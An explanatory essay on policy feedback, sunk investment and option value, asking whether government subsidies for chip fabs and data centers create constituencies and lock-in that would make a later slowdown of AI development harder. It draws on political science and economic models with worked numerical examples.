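# Policy feedback, sunk investment and the durability of AI commitments

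## How public spending can create its own defenders

Policy feedback is the effect of an existing policy on later politics, and through politics on later policy. Political scientists developed the idea largely to explain why pensions and other welfare programs are so hard to cut. People who receive government payments have a reason to defend them, and often the means to do so. Governments now also fund artificial intelligence through subsidies for chip factories, tax breaks for data centers and national AI projects. If the same logic holds, this spending creates groups that would lose from a later slowdown of AI and would punish politicians for one.

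A slowdown here means a public decision that delays, caps or halts the building or use of advanced AI. It could be a national limit on the computing power used to train a new model, or a county's refusal to permit another data center. Durability is how likely a policy or commitment is to survive a change of government, budget or opinion. A durable subsidy does not necessarily prevent a slowdown, because its recipients may want to keep their grants but care very little about how fast AI advances.

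### What governments pay for

A fab is a factory that makes semiconductor chips, including the specialized ones AI needs. A data center is a building full of computers, and the largest ones train and run AI models. Data centers can cover several football fields, and one campus under construction in Hutto, Texas, is planned to have 600 megawatts of capacity, according to Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026). Governments help pay for fabs with grants, loans and tax credits. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of AI companies, lists US federal support for the rest of the industry: direct investment in AI companies, tax credits for data center infrastructure, faster government purchasing of AI, help with sales abroad, and a $1 billion loan to restart the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which would power Microsoft's data centers. The institute's *Economic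 Development* notes that states and localities add tax breaks worth billions, which officials justify partly by the promise of jobs.

Critics already see a constituency for federal AI policy, meaning a group that gains from the policy and is organized enough to defend it. The Climate and Community Institute's *AI First* (2026), which argues for public control of economic planning, describes the policy as a "corporate takeover of state capacity". If that is right, it is harder to test whether public spending creates its own defenders. Companies that were powerful before the subsidies would probably defend their interests without them, and the spending would then be more a result of their influence than a cause of it.

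### Where the theory comes from

In 1935 the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider wrote, in a book about tariffs, that "new policies create a new politics", but for decades most political scientists continued to treat policy as the result of political forces. In *Protecting Soldiers and Mothers* (1992), Theda Skocpol examined the reverse effect through the pensions that the US government paid to Union veterans of the Civil War. After Congress made the pensions more generous, veterans organized to demand more. The agency that paid them grew into one of the largest in the federal government and lobbied for the program from inside. But the pensions also gained a reputation for patronage, and middle-class reformers concluded that the country should not build a wider system on the same lines.

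*When Effect Becomes Cause* (Pierson 1993) sorts findings like these into two mechanisms. The first is resources and incentives. A policy can give a group money, access to officials or a reason to organize. In Sweden, for example, unions administered the unemployment funds, which gave workers a strong reason to join. The second is information and interpretation, meaning what people conclude from a policy about their own interests and whom to thank or blame.

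Pierson borrows two conditions for this second mechanism from the political scientist Douglas Arnold. The effect of a policy must be visible, so that people notice a change and wonder about its cause. It must also be traceable, so that they can connect the change to a government action and to the politicians behind it. People are less likely to make that connection when the chain of causes is long. A manufacturer can see how a tariff helps its profits, but a shopper who dislikes a price will rarely think of trade policy. Tax breaks are especially hard to notice because, unlike ordinary spending, they are exempt from annual review in the legislature and produce few events that attract attention. Much of the support for data centers comes as tax breaks, so we would expect few people to notice it other than the companies that claim them.

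Policies can also persist without anybody lobbying for them. Pierson calls this lock-in, and takes the idea from economists' work on technology. Brian Arthur had identified four conditions that favor it:

- high set-up costs, which reward people for staying with one option;
- learning effects, as users get better at working with what they have;
- coordination effects, where each user gains from others' making the same choice;
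- adaptive expectations, where people back the option they expect to win, and so help it to win.

American housing and transport policy after the Second World War encouraged families and firms to invest in suburbs, which then limited what later governments could do about energy and even school desegregation. Pierson says lock-in is likely in infrastructure, which makes the argument relevant to data centers and the power plants that serve them. Lock-in is also difficult to study, because when it is complete, people stop discussing the alternative and there is no conflict to observe.

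Pierson wrote in 1993 that persuasive single cases of policy feedback were easy to find, but that nobody knew how common the effects were or which conditions produced them.

### The case of Social Security

The standard example is Social Security, the US public pension system, which Congress created in 1935 and funded through payroll taxes. Franklin Roosevelt supposedly chose that tax so that "no damn politician" could ever scrap the program. According to the Social Security Administration's *Luther Gulick Memorandum re: Famous FDR Quote*, the line first appeared in print in 1958, in Arthur Schlesinger Jr.'s history of the Roosevelt presidency. Whatever his exact words, the reasoning is that workers who have paid in will feel they have earned their benefits.

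Social Security gained its public defenders gradually. During the Second World War it still had few beneficiaries, and the officials who ran it did much of the work to protect it from cuts. Congress repeatedly expanded coverage and benefits in the 1950s, and Yellin, in *Bringing the Constituents Back In*, argues that historians have overlooked the massive letter-writing campaigns by ordinary Americans that accompanied those votes. The organization now called AARP, the main lobby for older Americans, grew partly by selling health insurance, first where no public coverage existed and later to fill the gaps in Medicare, the public health insurance program for the elderly. The gaps in public coverage created a market for this insurance, which gave people a reason to join.

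Andrea Louise Campbell's book *How Policies Make Citizens* traces the effect on individuals. According to a Scholars Strategy Network summary of the book, older people with low and middle incomes are more likely than wealthy ones to vote, donate to campaigns and write to their representatives when Social Security is at issue. Usually, the rich participate most. In the 1980s and 1990s, older Americans responded to proposed cuts to Social Security and Medicare with surges of letters that no other age group matched, and these helped to defeat the cuts. The Roosevelt Institute (2026), a progressive think tank, reports that 96 percent of Americans call Social Security valuable, and that 77 percent of Republicans and 83 percent of Democrats oppose cutting benefits.

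Lock-in also helped protect public pensions. Each generation of workers pays for the pensions of the one before. A switch to private accounts would therefore make one generation pay twice, for its parents' retirement and for its own. Pierson argues that this put major privatization out of Ronald Reagan's reach. The problem was much smaller for Margaret Thatcher because Britain had no mature earnings-related scheme, so she was able to shift a good deal of retirement provision to the private sector.

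There are two reasons to be cautious about applying this to AI. First, Social Security survived, but Congress reformed it in 1977 and again in 1983, when the dedicated taxes no longer covered the promised benefits. Second, Social Security is close to the best case for the theory, because the money comes regularly, from a named agency, to people who believe they paid for it. A tax break for a data center's owner has none of those features for most residents of the county.

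### Feedback in both directions

Policy feedback can be self-reinforcing, making a policy easier to keep or expand, or self-undermining, making it harder to keep, for instance because its costs create opponents. Early studies concentrated on self-reinforcing cases, which left the impression that spending programs automatically build the support they need to last. Galvin and Thurston reject that view in *The Democrats' Misplaced Faith in Policy Feedback*. A new policy may win over former opponents and become hard to reverse, but it may also never take hold or unravel over time.

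A policy can undermine itself when organized groups discover losses they had not foreseen, when politicians exploit voters' dislike of losing what they have, or when experts develop alternatives that make the existing policy look worse. European support for biofuels began with a coalition of farmers, manufacturers and environmental groups. As the effects on land use and food prices became clearer, part of that coalition turned against the policy, and the European Union reduced its support without ending it. Regulation can also provoke organized opposition. American business responded to the broad regulatory laws of the early 1970s by forming and reviving lobbies that spanned whole sectors, including the Business Roundtable.

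Scholars now group the mechanisms into five broad families, and each can work in either direction.

| Mechanism | How it can protect a policy | How it can weaken a policy |
|---|---|---|
| Economic returns | People and firms invest around the policy, so the cost of switching grows | Returns shrink, or switching turns out to be cheap |
| Groups and public opinion | Recipients gain money and a reason to organize; the wider public is content | Losers organize; a visible failure turns voters against the policy |
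| Information and attention | Busy officials leave a quiet policy alone; recipients seem deserving | A crisis forces officials to look; recipients seem undeserving |
| Budgets | A dedicated tax keeps the program out of yearly budget fights | The tax falls short, or fast-growing costs alarm budget officials |
| Administration | The agencies and contractors who run the program lobby for it | The agency lacks the means to do its job and fails in public |

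A single policy can set off several of these feedback effects at once. Its prospects depend on the balance among them, which may be quite different ten years after enactment.

### The chain that has to hold

In its fullest form, the claim about AI spending requires seven things to happen:

1. A government spends money, or gives up tax revenue.
2. Someone benefits, such as a company, its workers or a town.
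3. The beneficiaries notice.
4. They attribute the benefit to the policy or to the politicians responsible.
5. They organize to defend it.
6. Officials respond to them.
7. The policy survives an attempt to cut or reverse it.

The more steps a causal chain has, the less likely it is that all of them hold. If each of the six steps after the spending held four times in five, independently of the others, all six would hold only about a quarter of the time. These numbers are illustrative, and real steps are not independent, because a group that organizes well will also make sure its members notice what they stand to lose.

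Some routes don't need every step, either. A company that negotiated its own grant knows exactly where the money came from and probably already employs lobbyists, so it can complete steps 3 to 5 with little extra effort. Voters have to go through every step. Lock-in can work without anyone organizing, if reversal looks too expensive for anyone to propose. The claim could therefore hold for firms even if it fails for voters.

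Even with all seven steps in place, companies that defend a subsidy may not oppose a slowdown. A chipmaker may fight hard for its tax credit but regard a safety rule for AI models as other companies' concern. It would have more reason to oppose a cap that cut demand for its chips.

### What scholars have said about AI

Work from 2025 and 2026 that applies policy feedback theory directly to AI seems to be scarce, and the nearest pieces do not test it. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) comes closest to the claim. Barnett examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development, mostly through technical changes such as the spread of untracked chips, but also through political ones. As the economy, the military and daily life come to depend on AI, the immediate drawbacks of restraint become more prominent. Investors build data centers on the assumption that progress will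 continue, and AI companies lobby against limits. Barnett rates social dependence and public support as difficult to reverse, and company influence as reversible. Barnett also acknowledges that job losses or misuse of AI could turn the public against it, which would be self-undermining feedback, though the paper does not use that term.

Barnett's preferred restraint would ban training runs above a set amount of computing power but let people go on using existing models that were not themselves catastrophically dangerous. Data centers could therefore keep operating and earning. Their owners would lose expected growth, which would give them less reason to fight the rule than a shutdown would, though the loss would still matter to a company that had borrowed against that growth.

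Herrera (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime*, draws on Pierson's later work to argue that early choices about AI infrastructure may become hard to reverse. The paper is conceptual and offers its propositions for others to test. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026), a study of how 33 parliaments discuss AI and work, points out that politics can enter before stable groups of winners and losers have formed, because governments can choose early whether to speed up or constrain adoption. Pierson expected feedback to matter most in such settings, where interest groups are not yet well established and a small early advantage can grow. That may describe AI workers and host communities fairly, but it fits the companies badly, because technology leaders, Brookings reports, are already putting tens of millions of dollars into super PACs, the US campaign groups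 that can raise and spend without limit.

### How researchers separate cause from coincidence

Beneficiaries' support for a policy does not prove that the policy caused that support. They may have favored it all along, or a strong industry may have won both the subsidy and the later votes. Many studies address this problem with difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time in a group that received a benefit with the change in a similar group that did not.

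Suppose a researcher wants to know whether factories built with help from the clean-energy law of 2022 won votes for the party that passed it. In counties with a new factory, the party's share rises from 40 to 43 percent. In similar counties without one, it rises from 42 to 44 percent. The estimated effect is the difference between the two changes:

(43 − 40) − (44 − 42) = 1 percentage point

A before-and-after comparison would have attributed all three points to the factories, although two probably came from a national swing. A comparison of the final figures alone would have suggested that the factories lost the party votes. Subtracting twice removes both the national swing and the fixed differences between the two sets of counties.

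The method depends on the assumption that, without the factories, both sets of counties would have moved in parallel. Researchers cannot observe this directly, so they check whether the two groups moved together in earlier elections. That check can still miss a problem, because companies may have chosen counties that were about to change anyway. Workers may also commute from the comparison counties, in which case those counties would share some of the benefit and the estimate would be too small.

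After the Affordable Care Act of 2010, some US states expanded Medicaid, the public insurance program for people on low incomes, and others refused. Researchers who compared the two groups found that voter turnout rose modestly more in the states that expanded it. In Oregon, where an earlier expansion came close to a random experiment, turnout also rose, but the increase faded quickly. A study of AI subsidies could not detect that kind of fading if it ended at the first election after a factory opened.

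## Formal models of why temporary policies persist

Coate and Morris (1995), in *Policy Persistence*, propose that a temporary policy can persist because firms invest to take advantage of it, which makes the policy worth more to them. They found a gap in the usual explanation, which is that beneficiaries lobby to keep the policy. If farmers can organize well enough to keep a subsidy, they could presumably have organized well enough to win it, and it would exist today even if no earlier government had introduced it. The earlier introduction matters only if it changes what beneficiaries will do to keep the policy, as investment does. The *American Economic Review* published a version of the paper in 1999.

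### How a subsidy outlives its reasons

The model has one firm, one politician and two periods. In each period the firm operates either in its ordinary business or in a sector that the government may subsidize, and it pays a cost every time it switches. Even after paying that cost, the firm earns more in the second sector if the subsidy exists and more in its ordinary business if it doesn't.

Citizens lose more from the subsidy than the firm gains. The politician cares about both society's total wealth and personal consumption, so a large enough political contribution will buy a policy that makes society poorer. The price of passage is the smallest contribution that is enough to get the policy adopted.

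Suppose the subsidized sector pays the firm 6.5 a year more than its ordinary business, moving costs 3.5 in either direction, and the price of passage is 6. A firm that has not yet moved has to pay for the move before it can benefit, so the most it would offer for the subsidy is:

6.5 − 3.5 = 3

A firm that has already moved cannot recover that cost, and would have to pay another 3.5 to go back if the subsidy ended. The most it would offer is:

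6.5 + 3.5 = 10

A new proposal for the subsidy therefore fails, because the firm is willing to pay only 3, which is less than 6. If the subsidy already exists and the firm has moved, the firm is willing to pay 10 to keep it, so the subsidy survives. Moving raised the firm's willingness to pay by twice the switching cost.

The move must also be worthwhile for the firm. With the subsidy, it earns an extra 3 in the first year and 0.5 in the second, after paying the politician 6. Without a subsidy in the first year, it would lose money by moving early, so it stays where it is. The subsidy therefore exists in the second year if and only if it existed in the first.

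The politician's price of 6 is separate from the harm to citizens, which must exceed the firm's gain of 10. Otherwise, keeping the subsidy once the firm had moved would make society richer, and the subsidy's survival would be no puzzle. If citizens lose 22 a year, keeping the subsidy costs society 12 overall, and a politician who accepts 2 of social loss for each 1 of personal gain will ask for 6. Introducing the subsidy afresh would cost society 19, because the firm would gain only 3, and the politician would ask for 9.5. The firm's investment therefore raises the firm's offer and lowers the politician's price.

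These numbers are invented, and the result depends on them. The subsidy would pass in either case at a price of 2 and fail in both at 11. The model shows that the mechanism is coherent, but not how often real policies fall in the range where the outcome depends on history, or how many more years a subsidy lasts as a result. Researchers can test its predictions that policies persist more where they have led firms to sink more money, and that the effect disappears when switching is free.

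A policy's survival alone is weak evidence for this mechanism, because governments have other reasons to leave policies in place. *Policy persistence in environmental regulation* (2003), by Jinhua Zhao and Catherine Kling, models a government that sets emission standards without knowing how harmful the pollution is. If every policy change is costly, a sensible government will delay changes or make smaller ones, even without pressure from industry.

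Persistence can also prevent useful programs from starting. A subsidy's first-year benefits might exceed its cost to citizens for one year but not for two. Everyone could be better off if it ran for one year and stopped. But a politician who expects it to continue may refuse to introduce it, and the challenger at the next election cannot credibly promise to end it.

### Voters who cannot tell whether they will gain

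Policies can last without any sunk investment. Fernandez and Rodrik (1991) show in *Resistance to Reform* how a majority can vote down a change that would benefit most voters, because people don't know in advance who will gain.

Take 100 voters, of whom 40 work in industries that are sure to benefit from a reform. The other 60 work in industries that will shrink. The reform would bring $200 to each of the 40, and also to 20 of the 60, who would find better work in the growing industries. The last 40 would each lose $200. With full information the reform would pass by 60 votes to 40, and it would make the group $4,000 richer in total. But none of the 60 knows who the lucky 20 will be, so each of them expects:

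(20 × $200 − 40 × $200) / 60 = −$67

All 60 vote against the reform and it fails. The voters in this example are rational and have no special dislike of risk.

Uncertainty can also lead voters to make the opposite mistake and accept a reform that most of them come to regret. Once they find out how the reform affected them, they can repeal it. Voters who reject a reform don't find out how it would have affected them, so they will reject it again. This asymmetry creates a bias toward the status quo.

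Fernandez and Rodrik use the model to explain why businesses in Taiwan, South Korea, Chile and Turkey opposed trade liberalization when authoritarian governments introduced it, but later became its strongest defenders. Antonio Ciccone's comment, also called *Resistance to Reform* (2004), adds that people move into the activities that gain from a reform and then vote to keep it, even if they would have rejected it with full knowledge at the start. This mechanism is close to Coate and Morris's, but it works through votes instead of contributions.

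The bias favors whatever policy is already in force. Where governments subsidize AI and regulate it lightly, it works against a slowdown, because workers may not know whether a slowdown would save their jobs or hurt their employers. A government could promise to compensate the losers, but a majority that had secured the slowdown might later break that promise. If a government did impose a slowdown and most people found that they were no worse off, the bias would then favor keeping it.

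The model fits AI imperfectly. Its voters know the total effect of the reform and are unsure only of their own share. People disagree about the total effect of slowing AI, including whether it would prevent a catastrophe, so a vote against a slowdown might reflect that disagreement rather than voters' uncertainty about their own share.

### Governments that bind their successors

Governments sometimes try to limit their successors. Persson and Svensson (1989), in *Why a Stubborn Conservative would Run a Deficit*, consider a conservative government that knows a higher-spending one will replace it. By cutting taxes and borrowing, it can leave its successor with debts to service and less money to spend. Public spending then ends up between the levels each government would choose if it were always in power. This is worthwhile only if the conservative government is "stubborn", meaning that it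 cares more about its preferred level of spending than about the economic damage from taxes that are too low now and too high later. A left-wing government facing defeat has the opposite incentive, to pay off debt so that its successor has room to spend.

Pettersson Lidbom (1997), in *An Empirical Investigation of the Strategic Use of Debt*, tested this on 277 Swedish municipalities over seven elections. Right-wing governments that were certain to lose took on 15 percent more debt than those certain to stay in office, while left-wing governments took on 11 percent less. Four earlier studies using national or US state data had found no systematic evidence of such behavior. The Swedish result suggests that politicians sometimes borrow with their successors in mind, but it concerns general debt, not any particular program.

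That difference matters for AI because debt is a poor way to protect one program. It limits a successor's total spending, and a successor short of money may well cut chip subsidies. A model by Alberto Alesina and Guido Tabellini, which Pettersson Lidbom tested alongside Persson and Svensson's, is closer to the AI case. In it, the parties disagree about what to spend money on, and each may borrow to fund its own priorities while in office because repayment will reduce what is left for the other party's priorities. A government that favored AI could borrow to build data centers before it lost office. The sunk investment might then protect the data centers, though the debt itself would not.

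### Do AI investments fit the assumptions?

Coate and Morris's mechanism works best when an investment is worth little without the policy, but many data centers would probably keep much of their value. When a tax break expires, the owner of a finished data center loses only the tax break, and will keep operating the center where it is as long as customers cover the running costs.

The mechanism does not operate if the company would have built the data center anyway. Suppose the tax break saves it 4 a year. The tax break is then worth 4 to the company both before and after construction, so it fails both times at a price of 6 and passes both times at a price of 3. The company may lobby hard for the tax break, but having had it earlier did not make the company lobby harder.

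A slowdown differs because it threatens the investment itself, whoever paid for it. The investment then depends on there being no cap on AI development, so a company that built with its own money has as much reason to fight a cap as one that built with a grant. The model may therefore explain why heavy investment in AI makes a slowdown harder to achieve, without attributing much of that effect to subsidies.

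The company's loss would also depend on how governments enforce the cap. Barnett's preferred rule would let existing models keep running, but it requires monitoring that governments trust. Without such monitoring, Barnett warns, states might have to switch off their AI chips and let inspectors from rival states check, which would also remove the income from existing models. Better monitoring technology could therefore weaken opposition to a slowdown, because chip owners would have less to lose.

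The assumption of organized beneficiaries fits AI well. OpenAI nearly doubled its federal lobbying spending to $2.22 million in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic nearly tripled its own to $3.53 million, according to Digi.no's summary of Financial Times reporting, *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*. Google and Microsoft spent about $6.5 million and $5 million, roughly as much as in earlier years. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter alone. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, from the Project On Government Oversight, reports that lobbying rose in the third quarter while the industry faced bipartisan criticism and the prospect of more regulation. Companies would respond to that threat with or without subsidies, so the increase is not evidence that public money created the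 lobby.

Even organized firms can fail to act together. If keeping a subsidy costs 6 and two companies would each pay up to 5, they can afford it together, but the subsidy lapses if each waits for the other to pay. In Coate and Morris's appendix, this free riding can overturn the result that temporary policies persist. Free riding is probably a smaller problem in AI than in farming, because a few very large companies have most of the stake and some already pool their money in super PACs.

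The assumption that opponents are diffuse is much less plausible for AI. In the model, only the firm can lobby, because each citizen loses too little to bother, and Coate and Morris acknowledge that their result depends on this. If the citizens in the worked example were organized, they would offer up to 22 to end the subsidy and the firm could offer only 10 to keep it, so the subsidy would fail even after the firm had moved.

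Opponents of the AI industry organized for the 2026 elections. *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Chenoweth 2026) describes super PACs on both sides of the fight over regulation, and *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi 2026) reports on the money behind the pro-safety side. Groups backed by OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz wanted to block state AI rules and punish lawmakers who pushed them, according to *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan 2026). *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge 2026) found that these groups changed tactics when they met a backlash from both parties. Most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs supported then lost, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan 2026). Candidates lose for many reasons, so these losses don't prove that AI money hurt them, but the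 money did not buy the result the industry wanted.

Opponents are most concentrated near a planned data center. A few hundred neighbors may each expect to lose far more than an ordinary taxpayer loses from a federal tax credit, and they can all go to the same county meeting. They can also vote out the county board, whereas Coate and Morris assume that voters cannot replace the politician with one who is less open to lobbying. Local permits and tax breaks should therefore be less secure than federal ones, at least until construction begins and the company has sunk money into the site. A local refusal slows AI as a whole only if the company cannot find another site.

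### The same mechanism can protect safety rules

The model is symmetrical, so a temporary restriction can last for the same reason as a temporary subsidy. In the 1995 text, Coate and Morris apply it to loans from bodies such as the World Bank, which often require a government to change its policies. Suppose the firm from the worked example starts in the subsidized sector, and a lender offers the government a loan if it suspends the subsidy for one year. If the loan is large enough, the firm cannot outbid it and moves back to its ordinary business. The condition lapses after a year, but the subsidy never returns, because the firm would now pay only 3 to revive it and the politician would ask for 9.5.

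A safety rule for AI could work similarly. Suppose a company must spend 7 on secure facilities and testing equipment, then 3 a year to run them. Before the rule takes effect, the company would pay up to 10 to avoid the first year's costs. Once it has complied, repeal would save it only 3 a year. If a lobbying campaign costs 6, the company will lobby against the proposal but not for repeal.

That weakens the company's opposition to the rule, but the company would defend the rule only if it stood to lose something from repeal. If the rule deterred a rival that had not paid the 7, and this was worth 4 a year to the company, the company would come out ahead by 1 a year and might lobby to keep a rule it once opposed. It would have most reason to defend the parts of the rule that are expensive for newcomers, which may not be the parts that improve safety most.

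## Irreversible investment, the value of waiting and sunk costs

When the company in the last example considered repeal, it ignored the 7 it had already spent on secure facilities, because repeal would not return the money. That 7 was a sunk cost, meaning spending that no later decision can recover. Two related ideas are easy to confuse with it. An irreversible investment is spending on an asset whose owner could not recover most of its cost by reselling or reusing it. Option value is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. Irreversibility and option value matter before anyone spends the money, while waiting is still possible. Afterwards the money is a sunk cost, and only future costs and benefits should affect decisions.

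### When to finish a project

A project should continue only if its expected future benefits exceed its future costs, after accounting for the cost of closing it. Suppose a government has spent $8 billion on a fab and needs another $4 billion to finish it. If the finished fab will be worth $5 billion, the government should finish it, because it would lose $7 billion on the whole project but $8 billion by stopping. If the finished fab will be worth only $3 billion, the government should stop, unless cleanup and broken contracts would cost more than $1 billion.

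This calculation excludes past spending, but past spending still affects the result by reducing the remaining cost. The fab worth $5 billion was not worth starting at a cost of $12 billion, but it was worth finishing once only $4 billion remained to be spent. Continuing after heavy spending is therefore not in itself evidence of a mistake.

### Why a good project may be worth delaying

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Arrow and Fisher considered whether to develop a piece of wild land now or wait. Development is permanent, but preservation can be reversed later. If time will reveal how valuable the wilderness is, developing it now gives up the chance to use that information, a loss that is easy to overlook. Claude Henry published a similar argument the same year. Both results hold even if the decision-maker does not dislike risk.

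Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's book *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994) applied the same logic to companies. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, illustrates it with a widget factory. The price of widgets will either rise or fall next year and then stay at its new level. A factory built today may be profitable on average, but a firm that waits can avoid building one if the price falls.

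Traeger's *What's the Option?* (2013) shows that the environmental and business versions of option value differ, although Fisher had argued that they were the same. The environmental version measures what new information is worth to someone who has already decided to wait. The business version, from Dixit and Pindyck, measures how much better off the decision-maker is with the chance to wait than without it. The environmental value can be large even when it is right to build today.

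Waiting has option value only if people learn something while they wait. The OECD's guidance on cost-benefit analysis lists the opportunity to learn as a third condition, alongside uncertainty and irreversibility. A year's pause in building data centers has no option value if people know no more about the dangers of AI at the end of it.

### How political lock-in changes the decision

Suppose a government is considering an AI project that costs 100 to build. By next year everyone will know whether it is good or harmful. With probability 0.6 it is worth 200. With probability 0.4 it does 80 of harm if it runs, and none if the government shuts it down. Money next year is worth 0.9 of money today. Waiting a year loses 50 in business and delayed benefits, whether or not the government then builds.

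If the government waits, it will build only if the news is good:

0.9 × 0.6 × (200 − 100) − 50 = 4

If it builds now and has a real power to shut the project down, it can avoid the harm:

−100 + 0.9 × (0.6 × 200 + 0.4 × 0) = 8

If it builds now and cannot shut the project down, it has to live with the harm:

−100 + 0.9 × (0.6 × 200 − 0.4 × 80) = −20.8

The last two cases have the same project, odds and harm, and differ only in whether the government can act on bad news. Political lock-in is therefore enough to make building now the worst choice instead of the best.

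Building now is also better than waiting only if the government is at least 86 percent sure that it could close a harmful project. If the owners could demand more than about 11 in compensation for closure, waiting would be better even if the government were certain it could close the project.

Policy feedback makes this harder to judge, because the decision depends on whether the government will still be able to cancel the project next year, after construction has created jobs, suppliers and investors. A minister who is 95 percent sure of being able to cancel it today might be only 70 percent sure once it is running, and the calculation should use the lower figure.

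The loss from delay matters just as much. If waiting lost only 20, it would be the best choice in every case. If waiting lost 80, the government should build at once, even with no power to shut down. These numbers are invented. People who disagree about slowing AI often disagree about how large this loss is.

### Irreversible harm and irreversible prevention

Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, a draft of an article published in 2000, points out that environmental policy involves two kinds of irreversibility, one that favors acting early and one that favors waiting. Pollution can do permanent damage, so preventing it early has a benefit that an ordinary cost-benefit analysis misses. But prevention has sunk costs. A power company that installs filters cannot get its money back if the pollution turns out to be harmless, which is a reason to learn more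 before requiring them.

The second effect can be large. In the simplest version of Pindyck's model, the harm from each unit of pollution varies unpredictably over time, and the government can pay a sunk cost once to end all emissions. If the harm has no upward trend, the discount rate is 4 percent and volatility is 20 percent a year, the formula implies that the government should wait until the harm is twice as high as an ordinary cost-benefit test would require. A later note, *A remark on R.S. Pindyck*, confirmed the solution for this simple case but found an error in a version where damage grows with the square of pollution.

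Both kinds of irreversibility apply to AI. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) assumes that research cannot be undone, since "once we have learnt to build bombs, we will always know how to". A government that shuts down a data center cannot make people forget how to train the model that ran there. This favors caution about research in particular.

A slowdown also causes permanent losses. If it delays a treatment by two years, patients who die in those two years never benefit. A country that stops alone may lose a lead it cannot regain. Pindyck's model exaggerates one part of the loss from a slowdown, because the policy in the model is permanent, whereas a government can lift a pause. But Coate and Morris showed that temporary measures may outlast their purpose, so a cautious government should not assume that a one-year pause will end after one year.

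### Economic models of how fast to adopt AI

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which every sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may also cause a disaster. If it does, some of the sectors using it cannot switch back. Nobody knows at first whether a disaster is coming, and each year without one makes it less likely. The best policy is to adopt the technology gradually, beginning with the sectors where it could do least damage, and to speed up once the risk looks small.

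Their numerical example starts with a 20 percent chance that a disaster will ever happen. If one is coming, it takes 20 years to arrive on average. The damage is one to five times the output of each affected sector, and half the sectors using the technology cannot switch back. If the new technology improves by 2.6 percent a year, against 2 percent for the old one, full adoption takes about 40 years. Adoption is slow partly because learning is slow. After 20 years without a disaster, the estimated chance of one has fallen only from 20 percent to about 8 percent.

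If the new technology improves by 3.8 percent a year, full adoption takes almost 60 years. In this model, faster improvement justifies slower adoption because more capable technology also does more damage. Fast growth also means that a short delay takes little away from the very large benefits that come later. When the damage would be smaller than the technology's benefits, faster improvement instead justifies faster adoption.

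The pace in the example depends heavily on the assumption that society learns at the same rate however much it uses the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, considers the case where people discover harms only through use. For example, a laboratory test might not show how a social media algorithm changes behavior once millions of people use it. If learning requires use and adoption is reversible, even a fairly pessimistic government may want to adopt quickly to find out how harmful the technology is.

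Suppose AI brings benefits of 1 a year if the whole economy uses it, and has a 35 percent chance of also doing harm of 3 a year. On average it loses slightly in the first year, because 0.35 × 3 is 1.05. But full adoption would reveal whether it is harmful. If the government could then withdraw it, and next year's money is again worth 0.9 of today's, two years of this policy would be worth:

1 − 1.05 + 0.9 × 0.65 × 1 = 0.535

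If the government could not withdraw it, the average loss would continue into the second year, for a total of −0.095. The best response in Gans's model is then a partial trial, which with these numbers would cover about 46 percent of the economy and be worth about 0.09. Irreversibility makes full adoption a mistake here, but it doesn't justify refusing to adopt at all.

The newest of these models, from Koh and Sanguanmoo's *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), covers both kinds of learning. A company decides how far to scale up a technology that cannot be scaled back down. The company may know more about the dangers than the regulator, and it may bear less of the harm or capture more of the gains than society does. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the regulator can get the best worst-case result with an adaptive speed limit, a cap on scale that the regulator revises as evidence arrives. Roughly,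 a company that chooses to stay below the cap is responding to a danger the regulator has not seen, and society benefits from its caution.

They also prove that, among policies with this guarantee, such a limit is the only one the regulator would never want to abandon later. This result assumes that the regulator cares only about social welfare. A politician who also takes contributions, like the one in Coate and Morris's model, might abandon the limit under pressure from a firm that has already invested.

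None of the three models explains why adoption becomes irreversible. Acemoglu and Lensman assume a fixed 50 percent chance that a sector cannot switch back. Their ideal tax on a sector is proportional to that chance, so if subsidies created defenders who raised the chance from 25 to 50 percent, the tax should double just as those defenders were lobbying against it. In Gans's model, losing reversibility would weaken the case for learning through rapid use. In both models, political lock-in is a reason to begin more slowly, and a government that wants to move fast has a reason to first secure its power to stop.

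Pindyck argued in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (1990) that firms are especially sensitive to risk when they cannot undo an investment. A believable threat of a later cap should therefore make AI companies build less, or wait. But a company that expects its investment to deter the government from imposing the cap has an incentive to build as much as possible before the government decides.

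### Do people honor sunk costs?

Everyone in the examples so far has ignored money that they cannot recover, but psychologists have found that many people let it influence their choices. *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (Arkes and Blumer, 1985) reports an experiment in which 61 students imagined that they had bought a $100 ticket for a ski trip to Michigan and a $50 ticket for one to Wisconsin, which they expected to enjoy more. The trips turned out to be on the same weekend, and the students could not return or sell either ticket. More than half (33) chose the more expensive trip.

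In another question, closer to industrial policy, students imagined running an airline company and deciding whether to spend $1 million on a plane invisible to radar, when a rival had already begun selling a better one. Of those told that the money would finish a $10 million project that was 90 percent complete, 41 out of 48 would spend it. Of those told that an employee had just proposed the plane, only 10 out of 60 would. When Arkes and Blumer asked other students to estimate the plane's chance of financial success, the average was 41 percent among those whose imagined company had already invested and 34 percent among those whose company had not.

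In their best-known experiment, which used real money, they sold season tickets to 60 customers of a university theater, randomly assigning them to pay the full price of $15 or receive a discount of $2 or $7. Over the first five plays, those who had paid full price used an average of 4.11 tickets, compared with 3.32 and 3.29 in the discount groups. This evidence is weaker than it first appears, because only 54 people remained in the analysis, the differences were significant only on a one-sided test, and the groups did not differ significantly over the last five plays.

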